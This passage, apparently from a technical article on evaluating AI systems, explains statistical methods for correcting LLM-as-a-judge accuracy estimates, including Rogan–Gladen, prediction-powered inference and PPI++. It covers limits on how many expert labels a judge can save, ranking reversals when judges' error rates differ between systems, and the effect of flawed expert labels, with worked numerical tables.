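|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32% | 5 points |
| 0.90 | 34% | 7 points |
| 0.80 | 38% | 11 points |
| 0.70 | 42% | 19 points |
| 0.60 | 46% | 40 points |
| 0.55 | 48% | 80 points |

If experts labelled 200 random responses from this system and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be about 6 points. Of the judges in the table, only the one at 0.95 gives a smaller margin. Even this comparison favours the judge, because a team would have to label about 330 random responses to find 100 correct ones.

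Assuming an unlimited supply of judged responses, Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge estimates accuracy with a smaller variance than the same number of expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, and at that level the judge only matches the expert labels for a system that is right half the time. A judge with both at 0.90 helps when true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and one with both at 0.95 helps when it is between 6% and 94%. On a benchmark where the best system gets 5% right, even the 0.95 judge would give a larger variance than the expert labels alone.

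They also placed current judges on this scale. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and on preference tasks some of the judges' "errors" may be ordinary differences in taste.

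Correcting a judge's scores can even make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six systems on Chatbot Arena 100 times, each time using a different random share of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates. They counted how often the resulting ranking exactly matched the one from the human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes used for correction | Exact match, raw scores | Exact match, corrected scores |
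|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and the correction mostly added noise until more votes were available. (Its raw scores did worse in the last row because fewer responses remained to be graded.)

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the system's output, they also show directly how often the system is right, and the correction ignores this. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

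1. The judge grades 1,000 responses and accepts 48%.
2. Experts label another 200 random responses from the same system and accept 66 of them, or 33%.
3. The judge grades those 200 too and accepts 100, or 50%. It is therefore 17 points too generous on this sample.
4. The team subtracts 17 points from the score on the large set and gets 31%.

The experts' grades alone would have put the system's score at 33%. But the judge accepted a slightly higher share of responses in the small sample than in the large set, which suggests that correct answers happened to be overrepresented in the sample. The method adjusts the estimate for this.

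When the judge is poor, a difference between its two acceptance rates is weak evidence, and a full adjustment adds more noise than it removes. A weighted version, called PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

θ = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The best λ in this example is about 0.42, which gives 32%.

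*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance of all these methods. The table applies these formulas to a system with a true accuracy of 30%, using 200 random expert labels and 1,000 other judged responses.

| Method | Margin with q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 | Margin with q1 = q0 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
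| Rogan–Gladen | 10.9 points | 37 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 7.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough data, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in this situation. With the best λ, a poor judge makes the estimate almost no better or worse.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from a different set of responses than the one being scored. Suppose the team has only an old labelled set, in which half the responses are correct but the judge accepts 60%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 10-point excess from the judge's score of 48%, giving 38% when the truth is 30%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 30%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

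### How many expert labels a judge can save

The most a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the expert labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make expert labels go further than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This limit applies to yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen responses, however many responses the judge grades. For the judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, ρ² is 0.30 and the factor is 1.43, so combining its verdicts with 200 expert labels could give at most the precision of about 290 expert labels alone. For the judge at 0.6, the equivalent is only 207.

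In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. His software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no better than the system it grades, meaning that its rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true accuracy. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge correctly rejects the 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but half the answers it rejects are right. The factor here is 1.8. A judge that accepted every answer would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

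In the experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when strong models graded a much weaker one, Llama-2 7B. It also rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, instead gave the probability that each MMLU answer was right. Llama 3 70B was about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

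The limit of two doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, which can happen when the judge has a reliable reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to four. The limit of two also doesn't apply to a system that scores 30%, because the judge's agreement can't be both above 50% and below 30%. The general limit still applies, and it was only 1.43 in the example above.

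### When error rates differ between systems

A team comparing ten systems can estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for all ten only if the rates are the same for every system. The rates would differ, for example, if the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 on both system A and system B but caught fewer of A's wrong answers.

| | System A | System B | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 60% | B by 10 points |
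| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Raw score | 60% | 58% | A by 2 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 47% | A by 3 points |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 50% | 60% | B by 10 points |

Correcting both systems' scores with A's error rates makes the mistake larger. When the rates are shared, the corrected gap equals the raw gap divided by q0 + q1 − 1. For any judge better than chance, this widens the gap but keeps the order, so a shared correction cannot fix a reversed ranking.

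Such a reversal can happen simply because the systems are better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that grades yes-or-no questions by comparing responses with its own answers. Suppose the judge's answers are right on 70 of 100 questions. System A gets those 70 and 10 others right, and system B gets those 70 and 20 others right. The judge marks the other correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks every wrong answer correct because they match. It therefore scores A at 90% and B at 80%, although their true accuracies are 80% and 90%.

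Fiedler found a reversal in real data, using multiple-choice biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges saw each system's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct responses, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

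| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma truly led by 5 points, but the shared correction showed it trailing by 22 or 33, with intervals that excluded the true value. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the judge was so weak on Gemma's responses that the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger than on the rest.

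To test whether a judge's error rates are equal across systems, a team needs labeled answers from every system it compares. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in q0 + q1 − 1 between systems, with its confidence interval, before using a shared correction. Even when that difference is near zero, a shared correction can still be wrong. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero for both judges, and the two systems' true scores were within half a point of each other. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither confidence interval for the gap in scores included zero.

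With a modest number of labels, a difference in the judge's sensitivity between two systems can easily go undetected even when it is large enough to matter. With 100 correct responses from each system and a sensitivity near 0.9, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. If q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.6 and the second system's true accuracy is 60%, an undetected difference of that size would shift that system's corrected score by 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.6, or 8 points.

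Error rates can also vary with features of the responses, such as length. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and then averaging the results. This may remove part of the difference between systems, but every extra group needs its own labels.

### Fourteen judges that rarely reject bad outputs

When a new system's output has no expert labels, a team can still use expert labels for older systems' output. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all of it. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the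 feedback was invalid.

Combining the judges' votes has limits here, since every judge missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. The researchers instead start with the pass-rate formula. Each of the 14 judges scores each of the 14 systems, giving 196 scores. The formula predicts these scores from 42 unknowns: a true accuracy for each system, and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. A program looks for the values that best fit the scores, with a penalty for departing from those known from expert labels. This method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system.

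| Method | Error in a system's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing badly formatted verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Reject if at least four judges reject, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression with no labelled systems | 15.8 points |
| Regression with five labelled systems | 1.2 points |

Without expert labels, the regression did about as badly as the majority vote, although it had 196 scores to work with. With one labelled system, it matched the four-vote rule. (The researchers chose the threshold of four using labels for the same systems, so 2.8 is probably optimistic.)

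The final error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over tests that each held out one of the six labelled systems, whereas the first four rows give the largest error over all six. The systems were also very similar. Five of the six had true accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%, and estimating each system's accuracy as the average of the other five, without using the judges, would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average. Each test also needed labels for the other five systems, about 5,000 pieces of feedback. Labelling the five systems added for this study took an estimated 200 hours. The method suits a team that already has such labels and regularly tests new systems similar to the old ones.

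### Setting bounds on the error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address the case where a team has a few labels for the system itself. A small sample can make a judge's estimated error rates implausible, so their method limits how far the estimates can move:

1. Experts label a small random sample, and the judge grades both this sample and a much larger set.
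2. The team calculates a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates from the labelled sample.
3. A program finds the true accuracy and error rates that make all the labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping the error rates inside those ranges.

The default ranges are 75% credible intervals. If the judge accepts 54 of 60 responses that experts labeled correct and rejects 98 of 140 that they labeled incorrect, sensitivity must lie between roughly 0.84 and 0.93, and specificity between roughly 0.65 and 0.74. The ranges narrow with more labels.

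The method adds a small bias but reduces random variation. Shen and colleagues tested it on tasks such as estimating how often a model's responses are unsafe. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about the same improvement as 10% more expert labels would give. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

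These savings are useful, but they don't make a poor judge good. If a range excludes the judge's true error rate, the estimate is biased, and grading more responses won't remove the bias. A 75% range should miss the true rate about one time in four, though often not by much. On a benchmark where few responses are correct, a wrong range for specificity biases the estimate most, for the same reason that specificity accounted for most of the margin in the first example.

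### Wrong labels and defective items

All these methods treat the expert labels as true. They estimate the share of responses that the experts would accept, so any mistake by the experts carries over into the corrected score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts judges' confidence using human preference labels, acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of those labels.

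Even random mistakes by experts don't cancel out when scores are low. Suppose a system is right 10% of the time, and experts mislabel 5% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones. They accept 9.5% + 4.5% = 14% of the responses. Perfectly correcting the judge's score to match the expert labels would give 14%, and more labels of the same quality would only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

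Defective items cause a similar problem in the other direction. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, the experts grade by them anyway, and a system answers 90% of the questions correctly. If the system's mistakes never match a wrong reference answer, the experts accept 0.8 × 90% = 72% of its responses. A judge that also grades by the reference answers agrees with the experts every time, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 1 and the formula leaves the score at 72%.
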